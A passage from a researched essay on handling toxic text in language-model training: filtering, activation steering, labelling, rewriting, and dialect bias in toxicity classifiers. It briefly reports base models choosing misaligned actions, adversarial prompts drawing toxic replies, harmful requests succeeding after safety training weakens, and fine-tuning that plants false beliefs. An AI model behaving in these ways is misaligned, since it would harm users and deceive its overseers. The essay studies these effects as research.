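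Meta now describes filtering as part of its safety work. Its *Responsible AI* page describes mitigations for Llama 3 that begin in the training process. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) lists data filtering among the protections for Meta's Muse Spark model, along with safety training and product guardrails. Meta also states on its transparency site that it removes low-quality content from training data and applies safety safeguards.

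Meta has also started to train on much more of its users' writing. Llama 2's training data included nothing from Meta's products, but Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark lists publicly shared posts from Facebook and Instagram. The summary mentions cleaning, filtering and ratings but gives no thresholds. Meta does not say in any of these sources whether it removes text that is merely rude. It may have changed its mind about toxic language since 2023, or it may only have added filters against other dangers.

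### How steering works and why overlap matters

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the argument for keeping toxic text in training data. They mainly corrected the model with activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it generates text, without changing its trained weights.

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as long lists of numbers called activations. Many properties of the text correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers. To find a direction for toxicity, researchers run toxic and harmless texts through the model, record the activations, and train a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The probe's weights give the direction v that leads from harmless to toxic. Steering then moves the activations h the other way at every token:

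h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength. Li and colleagues used a version called inference-time intervention, which changes only some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. They steered the 30 heads (out of 384) where toxicity was easiest to detect, at strengths of 4, 8 and 12.

Steering still depends on labels for what counts as toxic. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) compares detoxification methods by what they require, and many that leave the base model unchanged still need a learned component such as a classifier or probe. If the labels treat dialect as toxic, the steering direction will have the same error as a filter would, but a developer can undo steering without retraining the model.

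Steering has side effects when the toxicity direction overlaps with the directions for other things. Li and colleagues measure this overlap with a quantity they call entanglement. If each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1, its entanglement is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j,

which is the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's. A value of 0 means that the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means that it lies on the same line as another. The absolute value is there because opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones. To take an invented case, suppose that the cosine between the directions for toxicity and for talk about football is 0.8. Steering by 8 units against toxicity also moves the model 6.4 units away from football. With a cosine of 0.2, it would move only 1.6.

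According to the superposition hypothesis, a network that has to represent more features than it has dimensions must store several of them in overlapping directions. Three features in a flat plane, for example, can't all be perpendicular. If their lines are evenly spread, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two are only 20 degrees apart, each of those has an entanglement of 0.94, but the third can be nearly perpendicular to both, with an entanglement of about 0.17. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether more training data gives a feature this kind of separation from the others.

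### Twelve features in four dimensions

The first experiment used a toy transformer, a tiny version of the type of network behind modern language models. It had four layers and a four-dimensional internal representation. Its training data came from three cyclic Markov chains, simple processes that step through the same four symbols under different rules. Each chain could produce four distinct sequences, so the model had to fit 12 features into four dimensions.

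A result known as the Welch bound limits how well N directions can avoid each other in M dimensions. The largest entanglement among them is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) = √(8 / 44) ≈ 0.43.

Twelve directions in four real dimensions cannot quite reach this limit, and the best possible arrangement gives 0.5. The toy model's well-represented features had an average entanglement of about 0.8, which is not close to either figure.

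Li and colleagues then made one chain rarer than the other two, by varying amounts, and trained the model ten times on each mixture. The rare chain's features were more entangled than the rest, but as its share of the data grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the average of the other features. By analogy, a heavily filtered corpus contains so little toxic text that the model may entangle toxicity with more common, unrelated concepts, and strong steering would then damage those concepts too.

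The toy result supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. More data made a neglected feature as clear as the others, but no clearer. The toy model also has only four dimensions, compared with the 1,024 that Li and colleagues give for their larger model. Nobody knows how many features a real language model has to fit in, so nobody can work out how crowded it is.

### Adding 4chan to clean web text

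For their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from scratch on six mixtures of text. Each mixture had the same amount of clean text, roughly 20 billion tokens from C4. Five also had added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted and often hateful discussion, which made up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. The posts came from a published archive of the forum's "politically incorrect" board. Li and colleagues trained the model twice on each mixture, with different random seeds.

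Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so a shortage of ordinary text can't explain the results. But the models with more 4chan data also saw more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens. The researchers therefore compared general knowledge at equal token counts, using a multiple-choice exam called MMLU. Accuracy rose from 31.2% without 4chan to 32.8% when 4chan made up 20% of the training data, then fell to 31.4% when it made up 25%. Random guessing scores 25%, so this shows only that the forum posts did no obvious harm to a model that knew very little.

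They next looked for a clearer representation of toxicity by training a probe on each attention head in the 0% and 25% models, using 8,960 ToxiGen texts that people had rated for toxicity. The probes were more accurate in the model that had seen 4chan, by a small but statistically clear average of about one percentage point (p = 0.0002), and more of its heads yielded especially accurate probes. These heads matter more than the average because steering acts on them.

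Probe accuracy measures how well toxic and harmless texts separate, not entanglement, which is how far the toxicity direction overlaps with other features. Li and colleagues did not measure that overlap in Olmo-1B, so the inference from the toy model to Olmo-1B rests on how the steered models behaved.

To measure that behaviour, they sampled 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts and scored the outputs from 0 to 100 with the Perspective API. They also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text to see how much the correction raised it. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on data that was 10% 4chan, and lower values are better throughout.

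| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
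| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model on both tests. After each correction, it was less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen. With weak steering, its score was less than half the clean model's, at almost the same loss. Even a plain instruction to be respectful worked better on the 4chan model. The steered models' toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data grew to 10%, then rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

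### How far the result goes

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength overstates the benefit, because medium and strong steering damage the 4chan model more. Strong steering raises that model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which is a large increase to accept for polite output, since it takes perplexity from about 14 to about 25.

Comparing the models at similar loss is fairer. The 4chan model has a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, and the clean model has a loss of 2.88 with strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model is still far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). Its advantage at this loss therefore appears only on ToxiGen, whose texts also trained the probes and whose prompts are about minorities, a frequent target of abuse on that 4chan board. With weak steering, the two models have nearly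 equal losses, and the 4chan model is less toxic on both tests.

Supervised fine-tuning is also much closer than activation steering to how developers usually turn a base model into an assistant, and with fine-tuning the gain was small, at 1.65 points on ToxiGen and 2.22 on RealToxicityPrompts. On the 4chan model, fine-tuning mostly cancelled the toxicity that 4chan had added.

Preference training gives the argument better support. It lowered the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts to 13.02, compared with 29.67 for the clean model, and the two had almost the same loss. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose set, so the procedure was standard rather than designed around a toxicity direction. I find this the most persuasive result in the paper. It does not show whether preference training removes toxicity or only suppresses it. It also does not test Meta's claim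 about needing fewer examples, because the amount of post-training data stayed the same.

After preference training, ToxiGen scores were lowest with 15% 4chan data (26.88), while RealToxicityPrompts scores were lowest with 10%, so 10% should not be treated as a general rule. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment and describe 25% as deliberately exaggerated.

The smallest share of 4chan text in the experiment, 5%, is far more than most developers would have to decide whether to keep. Meta's classifier marked only 0.2% of Llama 2's documents as toxic, and although different tools give different figures, far less than a tenth of ordinary web text comes from 4chan. The experiment therefore tests the effect of deliberately adding hateful text. Its clean baseline, C4, had already been through a word filter but still contained some toxic documents.

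Whether the difference matters depends on whether a model needs a certain share of toxic text or a certain amount. The 10% mixture held roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan. If 0.2% of Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens were toxic, that would be 4 billion, twice as much. Even a filtered corpus of 10 trillion tokens might hold 3 billion, on the estimate given earlier. If the amount matters, filtering at that scale may do little to hinder later correction, and adding toxic text may do little to help it. If the share matters, nearly all current models are trained on a far smaller share than the one that worked. Li and colleagues changed both together, so their results don't show which one matters.

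The experiment also can't separate the effects of toxicity from those of informality. 4chan posts are short, conversational and full of slang as well as abusive, and no model in the comparison was trained on the same amount of friendly forum text. Some of the benefit may come from adding a register that C4 underrepresents. The study therefore provides less direct support for keeping slang in training data than its title suggests.

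Li and colleagues scored all the outputs with Perspective and report no human ratings to check its scores. This is a particular concern on ToxiGen, because Perspective tends to treat mentions of minority groups as toxic. A word list in the paper's appendix shows one way this could distort the result. Li and colleagues trained a probe for toxicity at each layer of two models and listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to the best probe's direction. They counted about 6 toxic items for the clean model and 11 for the one trained with 4chan, and took this as a sign of better understanding. But the first list also includes "Gay" and "rapper", and the second includes "Jew" and "Jews". Steering away from such a direction could lower the score partly by making the model avoid these subjects. The directions used for steering came from individual heads and may have been cleaner, but people would have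 to read the outputs to find out.

### Replies and later work

The main experiment used a small model and about 20 billion tokens of clean text, around one five-hundredth of what leading developers now report using. No published study seems to have repeated it at close to the scale those developers use. The replies from 2025 and 2026 mostly test related claims.

The most useful qualification comes from *Deep Ignorance*, which compares Li and colleagues' result with its own finding on biological knowledge and suggests that the two concern different things. Toxicity is a tendency that a model can show without precise knowledge. Facts about viruses are precise and come from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents can leave a lasting gap in what the model knows. On this account, exposure may help a model resist bad behaviour, while filtering remains the better tool against dangerous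 knowledge. The distinction is a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence from both sides. Under it, a developer can consistently filter out weapons research and keep rude forum threads.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports the idea with larger models and a different behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models cut the rate at which the base models chose misaligned actions from 45% to 9%, a greater improvement than removing discussion of misbehaving AI. The paper presents this as agreeing with Li and colleagues. I think the agreement is only partial, because many of the added documents show an AI considering a bad action and then rejecting it. These documents pair the bad option with a reason to refuse it, which 4chan rarely does. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models worse.

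Raw abuse may be an unnecessarily crude way to teach a model the difference between safe and harmful text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* varied the starting point of interventions such as removing and rephrasing harmful content. With earlier starts, linear probes separated safe from harmful examples more cleanly, and the models were easier to steer towards safe output. With ordinary text generation, however, starting 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining often gave the most robust models, so clearer internal separation did not always mean better behaviour.

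A rival explanation is that the separation arises in post-training. For *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers deleted growing numbers of weights from models and compared the fall in harmful responses with the loss of general ability. If harmful responses depend on their own set of weights, deleting those weights should reduce them sharply with little loss of general ability. This pattern emerged gradually as Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model was trained. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, it depended largely on the model's tendency to refuse requests, and collapsed when the researchers disabled that tendency. They suspect that refusal training reorganises the weights, but they can't fully separate its effect from that of additional training in general.

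If they are right, developers may get much of the separation from post-training, whatever their corpus contains. This does not refute Li and colleagues, because harmful responses are a different behaviour from toxic language. All the versions of Olmo 3 also shared the same pretraining, so the comparison can't show how a different corpus would have changed the result.

Steering has also improved on models whose developers did not add 4chan data to aid it. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) tests a method that adapts the steering to different clusters of activations. On 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, it reports relative reductions in toxicity of up to 43% when scored by a classifier and up to 42% when scored by a language model, with the largest gains on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. It also reports no loss of general language ability compared with the unsteered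 models. Because the two scoring methods agree, the improvement is less likely to be a quirk of one of them.

Other methods reduce the side effects by steering only when necessary. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of harmful output and ways to prevent it, describes conditional activation steering, which applies a correction only after detecting that an input belongs to a target category. This could help with informal language, because a friendly message in slang should not trigger the correction unless the detector mistakes the slang for abuse.

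*GAPS* (2026) goes further by selecting individual neurons to steer. At the same level of toxicity, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model kept substantially more of its MMLU score with this method than with less selective steering. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, all the methods kept about the same amount over most of the range. As selective steering improves, developers have less need for an unusually distinct toxicity direction to begin with, and so less reason to add toxic text on purpose.

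## The case for labelling or rewriting the text

If a forum thread contains both an insult and a correct answer to someone's question, a filter that deletes the thread loses the answer, but training on the thread unchanged also teaches the model the insult. People who favour labelling or rewriting consider both outcomes wasteful. They would either mark the insult, so that the model learns when to expect such language, or replace it with something milder before training.

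Labelling and rewriting both need a classifier to find the toxic text, as filtering does. A classifier mistake does less harm with labelling than with filtering, because harmless text with the wrong label stays in the corpus and the model can still learn words and facts from it. Rewriting can also keep the content, depending on the rewriter.

### How labelling works

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia developed two kinds of label in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023). They cut their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one for toxicity with the Perspective API. The first method, MEDA (metadata augmentation), puts a score in front of the sample, given as 0.5 if the sample scored at least 0.5 and as 0.1 if it scored below 0.1. The second, INST (instruction augmentation), uses a sentence in plain English instead. Samples that scored between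 0.1 and 0.5 get no label, and neither does a random share of the rest, so the model also trains on toxic and non-toxic text without labels. INST labelled about 35% of the samples.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled each sentence separately in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They added two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for good text and one for bad, and used the Detoxify classifier to choose between them. This method, which they call conditional training, worked much better with a label on every sentence or line than with one per document.

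Here is an invented thread in each format, with GOOD and BAD standing for the special tokens.

| Method | Training example |
|---|---|
| MEDA | toxicity: 0.5 My dog opened the fridge again. Buy a lock, you idiot. A child lock costs about four pounds. |
| INST | This is a toxic post. Post: My dog opened the fridge again. Buy a lock, you idiot. A child lock costs about four pounds. |
| Control tokens | GOOD My dog opened the fridge again. BAD Buy a lock, you idiot. GOOD A child lock costs about four pounds. |

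Only the last format separates the insult from the advice about the lock. Training then proceeds as usual. In use, the developer puts the non-toxic label before the prompt, and the model continues with the sort of text that followed that label in training. A model trained with control tokens also learns to predict the tokens themselves, so it could write BAD and then continue with toxic text. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a longer account of the same experiments, explains that in the toxicity experiments the researchers prevented this by setting the probability of both tokens to zero.

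### Why a label might beat a filter

In theory, a label and a filter can have the same effect on what a model writes. If every text x that passes a classifier gets the label "good", then by Bayes' rule

P(x | good) = P(x) / P(good) for texts that pass, and 0 for all others.

In a labelled corpus, the text marked good has the same distribution as a corpus from which a filter has removed everything that fails. A perfect predictor trained on the labelled corpus and prompted for good text would therefore write just like one trained on the filtered corpus. Labelling can do better than filtering only because real models are imperfect, and may learn grammar, facts and vocabulary from the bad text that they would not learn from the good text alone. This matters most when the standard is strict, because a strict filter leaves little to train on.

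The Nvidia experiments fit this account. Prabhumoye and colleagues trained models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on RealToxicityPrompts. On average, filtering reduced toxicity probability by 17%, MEDA by 54% and INST by 61%. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, filtering reduced it by 20% and INST by 70%. The labelled models did about as well as the baseline on five standard language tasks.

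But the filter in this comparison was lenient. It replaced only samples that scored 0.5 or more, about 4% of the corpus, whereas INST labelled samples non-toxic only if they scored below 0.1. Filters with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.35 did better than this one but worse than INST. Prabhumoye and colleagues tried nothing stricter because they would have struggled to find enough non-toxic text to replace what they removed. Welbl and colleagues' filter at 0.1 had cut toxicity probability by roughly a third to a half, so much of INST's advantage may come from its stricter standard. Still, a filter at 0.1 would have left only about a third of Nvidia's samples, and INST applied that standard without discarding any.

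The benefit also depends on putting the label in front of the prompt. Without it, the improvement from INST shrank by 54 percentage points, to roughly 7%, which is less than the filter achieved. A company that runs its own chatbot can add the label to every prompt, but a company that publishes a model's weights cannot make anyone do so. Users could also choose the toxic label, which Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge would produce toxic text.

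Their results mostly contradicted one of their reasons for keeping toxic text. They expected filtering to make models worse at recognising offensive language, but models trained on filtered text improved slightly more at this than those trained on labelled text, except at the largest size. A filter that removed whole documents without replacing them did lower recognition by 8%, perhaps more because it left less text to train on than because it removed toxicity.

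### Control tokens from the start of training

Korbak and colleagues trained much smaller models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens. They had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt and averaged the Detoxify scores. The average was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training, a reduction of more than 90%. Filtering also did well, but conditional training gave the best combination of low toxicity and general ability. It also matched or slightly exceeded ordinary training on a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

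Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the labels have to be there from the start, by training models in the ordinary way on the first half of the data and adding labels for the second half. These models were more toxic than the ones that had labels throughout, and models that got labels only for the last tenth were worse still. This favours early labelling over late correction, although the late correction was fine-tuning with the same labelling method. They also tried reinforcement learning, but left it out because they could not get competitive results. The results therefore can't be used to predict how labelling would compare with current post-training.

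Adversarial prompts could still draw offensive replies from the model conditionally trained on labelled text. Another language model wrote these prompts over ten rounds, building on the ones that had worked best. The conditionally trained model stayed far less toxic than the ordinary one, by up to a factor of ten, but its toxicity score kept rising without levelling off.

A developer may not need to label all the data. Korbak and colleagues cite Google's PaLM 2, a large model from 2023, where adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data gave good results for toxicity. Li and colleagues later compared MEDA and INST with activation steering and reported that steering balanced politeness and ability better.

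### Whether a model heeds the label

More precise labels can be less effective. When Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced MEDA's two values with exact scores such as 0.67, the reduction in toxicity probability fell from 36% to 7% in their smallest configuration. Each exact score appears less often, which probably makes its meaning harder for the model to learn.

A later method is to ask the model for the bad behaviour during training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 persuasive and toxic replies from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum. They added an instruction to each training prompt, such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post". The idea is that if the instruction already accounts for the rudeness, training does less to make the model rude by default. Four of the five instructions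 led to less harassment than training with a neutral prompt and requesting good behaviour only when the model was used.

The fifth instruction, which asked for a response that would trigger a moderation tool, did not work. Stronger wording worked better, and early experiments suggested that the protection may fade as training continues. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tested the method on broader misconduct. Calling the assistant "malicious" in the training prompts almost eliminated the misconduct, while calling it "evil" had much less effect. A developer would struggle to predict that difference, so each label needs testing.

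Some evidence also suggests that models can understand a label and still learn the labelled content. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents that contained false claims, with a disclaimer at the top of each. The disclaimers weakened the models' belief in outrageous claims but had little or no effect on their belief in plausible ones, even though the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked. Tone differs from facts, because a rude reply contains no claim for the model to believe, but the result suggests that an unlabelled prompt may still draw on what the model learned from labelled text, as it did with INST.

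Another option is to let the model read toxic words without training it to write them. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) presents a method called SLUNG, which changes the training objective for individual risky tokens. In the fridge thread, the model would use "idiot" as context for the advice that follows, but training would not reward it for predicting the word. SLUNG resembles the token penalties that Coalson and colleagues used, and it requires no label when the model is used. The researchers have not yet used SLUNG to pretrain a model from scratch.

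### Rewriting toxic text

Rewriting removes the need for a label by changing the text itself. The pipeline in *Detoxification for LLM* starts by asking a language model to rewrite a toxic text politely without changing its meaning. As that model writes, a second, smaller model trained on hate speech predicts the next token too. A large difference between their predictions indicates a high risk of toxic wording. The pipeline measures this difference, δ, and converts it to a strength between 0 and 1:

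α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)).

It then finds the tokens that the toxic model prefers most strongly compared with the main model, and lowers their scores:

new score = main model's score − α × |toxic model's score|.

With a larger α, the pipeline suppresses more tokens and suppresses each more heavily. It produces 18 versions of each text and ranks them by λ(1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ)(similarity to the original), with λ set to 0.5 in the main test. The highest-ranked version replaces the original.

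The researchers applied this to a collection of hate speech and fine-tuned GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, on 640 of the rewritten texts. On prompts from ToxiGen, the untreated model scored 0.54 for both toxicity probability and expected maximum toxicity. Fine-tuning lowered these to 0.18 and 0.20. The paper's abstract gives the starting points as 0.42 and 0.43, but its results table lists those as the scores of the best earlier methods.

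The suppression step seems to account for most of the reduction in toxicity. GPT2-XL still had a toxicity probability of 0.48 after fine-tuning on texts that a model had rewritten in response to the prompt alone, compared with 0.26 when suppression was added, before any ranking of alternative versions. The experiment used Detoxify both to rank the rewrites and to grade the final model, which probably makes the result look better than it is. It also fine-tuned a model that had already learned from unedited web text, so it does not test whether rewriting a corpus before pretraining would keep a model from learning insults.

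### Combining the methods

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used rewritten text in pretraining. They gave web pages a harm score from 0 to 5 and left those that scored 0 unchanged. A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explain their risks, in styles that ranged from podcasts to classroom lectures. It turned pages with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into educational articles about ethics. The rewritten material came to more than 100 billion tokens.

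They also inserted a warning tag at a random 5% of positions in unsafe passages. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure considers several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. Unlike MEDA and INST, this method needs no label in the prompt, because the probability the model assigns to the tag is used to detect toxicity.

Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on successively richer data mixtures. They then gave the models safety training, followed by training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

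| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unedited web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with ethics articles | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags that also guide the output | 8.4% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model more compliant. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model never learned how to respond to unsafe material. Adding the rewritten pages then reduced the success rate by about ten points. These results support the view that deletion alone is wasteful. Average performance on nine standard tests barely changed, from 42.8% with unedited text to 42.9% with the rewritten pages, refusals and ethics articles.

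The tags were much less effective when the model saw them only during fine-tuning, and that model complied with about 30% of harmful requests. The refusal dialogues are harder to interpret because they closely resemble the test and would be expected to help with it. The study concerns dangerous requests, so it is weak evidence about whether a model insults people or handles slang well.

### Labels inherit the classifier's errors

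Prabhumoye and colleagues accept that Perspective's bias against marginalised groups can affect their labels. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 harmless posts contain slang, and that the classifier wrongly flags 30% of the slang posts but only 3% of the others. It then flags 30 slang posts and 27 others. Slang posts make up 10% of all the harmless posts, but 53% of those labelled toxic and 7% of those labelled non-toxic. A model trained on these labels learns to associate slang with toxicity, and if asked for non-toxic text, it would use slang about a quarter less than people do in harmless posts. It can still learn from all 100 slang posts, whereas a filter would have removed 30.

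*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that filtering out medical knowledge can work despite noisy labels if pretraining uses enough compute. This finding is less reassuring for dialect, where labelling errors follow a pattern that a larger model would presumably learn more accurately.

Jokes can also cause errors. While choosing a classifier, Maini and colleagues tested a Llama model on a web page about homemade robotic sunglasses, which opens with a mock-apocalyptic description of the sun. The model gave the page a harm score of 4 out of 5, citing self-harm and "potential radiation exposure". Their pipeline would have turned a page with that score into a refusal. They chose other models for scoring, but used the higher of two scores for each page to miss as little harmful text as possible, which also increases false alarms.

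### Narrower language

A model that always writes under a non-toxic label may also have a narrower range of expression. In the Nvidia corpus, 18% of the samples from one collection of books scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, compared with under 1% for Wikipedia. The label could therefore steer a model away from the language of fiction and towards that of encyclopaedias. This is an inference from the training data, as Prabhumoye and colleagues did not test the register of the output.

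Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training made word choice somewhat less diverse. *Detoxification for LLM* reports a much greater loss after fine-tuning GPT2-XL on rewritten text, with the share of distinct two-word sequences in its output falling from 0.43 to 0.22. The researchers warn that their method can weaken tone, sarcasm and emotional intensity.

Polite wording can also leave the prejudice in place. In one of the rewritten examples, a bookseller describes feeling uneasy whenever a black man enters the shop. The text contains no insults, but it would still expose a model trained on it to a hostile generalisation, now in respectable-sounding language.

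### The rewriter's voice

Rewriting can also change a text's form and who seems to be speaking. In an example from Maini and colleagues, their pipeline turned a photo archive's caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a parent and a child. The opening explains that lynching was wrong, but replaces the place and date with "a long time ago" and adds trees that are not in the caption.

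Current models make personal writing more formal even when it contains nothing toxic. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcripts of speech. For each of the 13 style features he measured, all three models shifted the stories in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while vocabulary became more varied. In one story about a break-up, "I'm absolutely broken" became "I am absolutely broken". An instruction to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by only 32%. van Nuenen asked for improved or rewritten stories, so a request to remove only insults might have a smaller effect. But even a weak version of this tendency, applied to billions of posts, would make them more alike.

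The risk is greater for dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models and found that all of them favoured Standard American English even when the user wrote in AAE. Activation steering reduced this preference more than prompting did, so a developer could partly correct a model used for rewriting. But AAE speakers may still dislike a model's imitation of their dialect. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites earlier research in which African American users found AI writing tools alienating both when the tools failed to recognise AAE and when they tried to imitate it. It also cites a study in which AAE speakers rated chatbots lower as the density of AAE features in the replies increased. Labelling the text instead of rewriting it would at least keep the speakers' own words in the corpus.

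## The case against toxicity filters from research on dialect

Removal, labelling and rewriting all begin with a classifier that flags texts as toxic, and researchers who study dialect object to that step. In their view, toxicity is a particular reader's judgement and depends on who is speaking to whom. If the readers don't know a community's way of speaking, a classifier trained on their judgements will score the community's ordinary speech as harmful. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, therefore criticise the usual practice of averaging a few people's ratings into one correct label.

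Many of these researchers consider the error unjust as well as inaccurate. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, describe treating AAE as a more toxic or less proper kind of English as linguistic discrimination. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that systems that recognise harm by its vocabulary also protect people badly, because they flag friendly slang and miss threats in ordinary words. They concede that the evidence for the two errors comes largely from different groups, so the claim that both affect the same people is partly an inference.

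### How the error arises

The problem starts when researchers collect examples. Abuse is rare in a random sample of posts, so they usually search for it with keywords. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) describes one dataset that began with a crowdsourced list of hate-speech terms. Some terms associated with African American English (AAE) were much more common on Twitter than the rest of the list, so tweets in AAE were overrepresented in the results.

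Raters then judge each post without its context. In another widely used dataset, of about 100,000 tweets, they saw only the text, without the author's profile or the conversation. Nearly half of the raters were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues note that the dataset's creators did not consider whether this affected the labels. A rater who doesn't know AAE may take "I saw his ass yesterday" as crude or hostile, although it means "I saw him yesterday".

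A classifier trained on these labels learns which words tend to accompany the toxic label. In the same dataset of 100,000 tweets, Zhou and colleagues found that the correlation with toxicity was 0.67 for swear words, 0.26 for slurs and other possibly offensive names for minorities, and 0.04 for neutral terms such as "gay" and "Muslim". Swearing is therefore a useful clue on average, but it misleads the classifier when friends swear at each other affectionately. This raises the false positive rate (the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags) for any community that uses these words in a friendly way.

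Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that the Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and the African American English version 95%. Spelling alone can raise a score. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared "I can't forget you" with "Cant fuhgit you", which contains no swearing and mentions no group. Perspective's score rose from 0.04 to 0.24. Detoxify, which Korbak and Coalson used to select training text, went from 0.03 to 0.76, and a version designed to be less biased went from 0.02 to 0.53.

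### Finding AAE automatically

To compare dialects, researchers need large samples of each. Most get them with a classifier that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) described in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. It was trained on 59.2 million tweets sent in 2013 by 2.8 million users in the United States. No user had stated their race, so Blodgett and colleagues matched each tweet's location to a census area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people and averaged the racial make-up of the areas from which each user tweeted.

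The model has four word lists, one for each of four census groups (Black, white, Hispanic and Asian), and each list gives every word a probability. A tweet can mix words from several lists, and the mix tends to resemble the author's neighbourhoods. To fit the model, a program repeatedly assigns each word to a list k, with a chance proportional to

(the word's probability on list k) × (nₖ + απₖ) / (n + α).

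Here n is the number of other words in the tweet, nₖ is how many of them are currently on list k, and πₖ is that group's share of the population in the author's neighbourhoods. The constant α sets how much weight the neighbourhood data gets, and Blodgett and colleagues set it to 10.

Suppose an author tweets from areas that are 70% Black and 30% white, and the program has put nine of a tweet's ten words on the white-aligned list. For the tenth word, the second factor is (0 + 7)/19 ≈ 0.37 for the Black-aligned list and (9 + 3)/19 ≈ 0.63 for the white-aligned one. The other nine words outweigh the demographics of the areas, so the program can treat one person as writing in different dialects at different times.

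The resulting labels match what linguists know about AAE. The habitual "be", as in "She be working Saturdays", was about 12 times as common in the Black-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "sholl" for "sure", 30 were at least as likely to appear on the Black-aligned list as elsewhere.

Later studies usually count a tweet as AAE if the model gives it a probability of at least 80%. Blodgett and colleagues warn that many African Americans do not speak AAE and that some of its speakers are not African American. The model is also weak on very short tweets. In a sample that Ghimire (2025) reproduces in *How AI Fails*, the single abbreviation "Smh" ("shaking my head") is assigned a 90% probability of being AAE.

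### Bias in the labels

In 2019, Sap and colleagues used this dialect classifier to study two sets of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. In the first set, of about 25,000 tweets, the probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42. In the second, of about 100,000, it correlated with the label "abusive" at 0.35.

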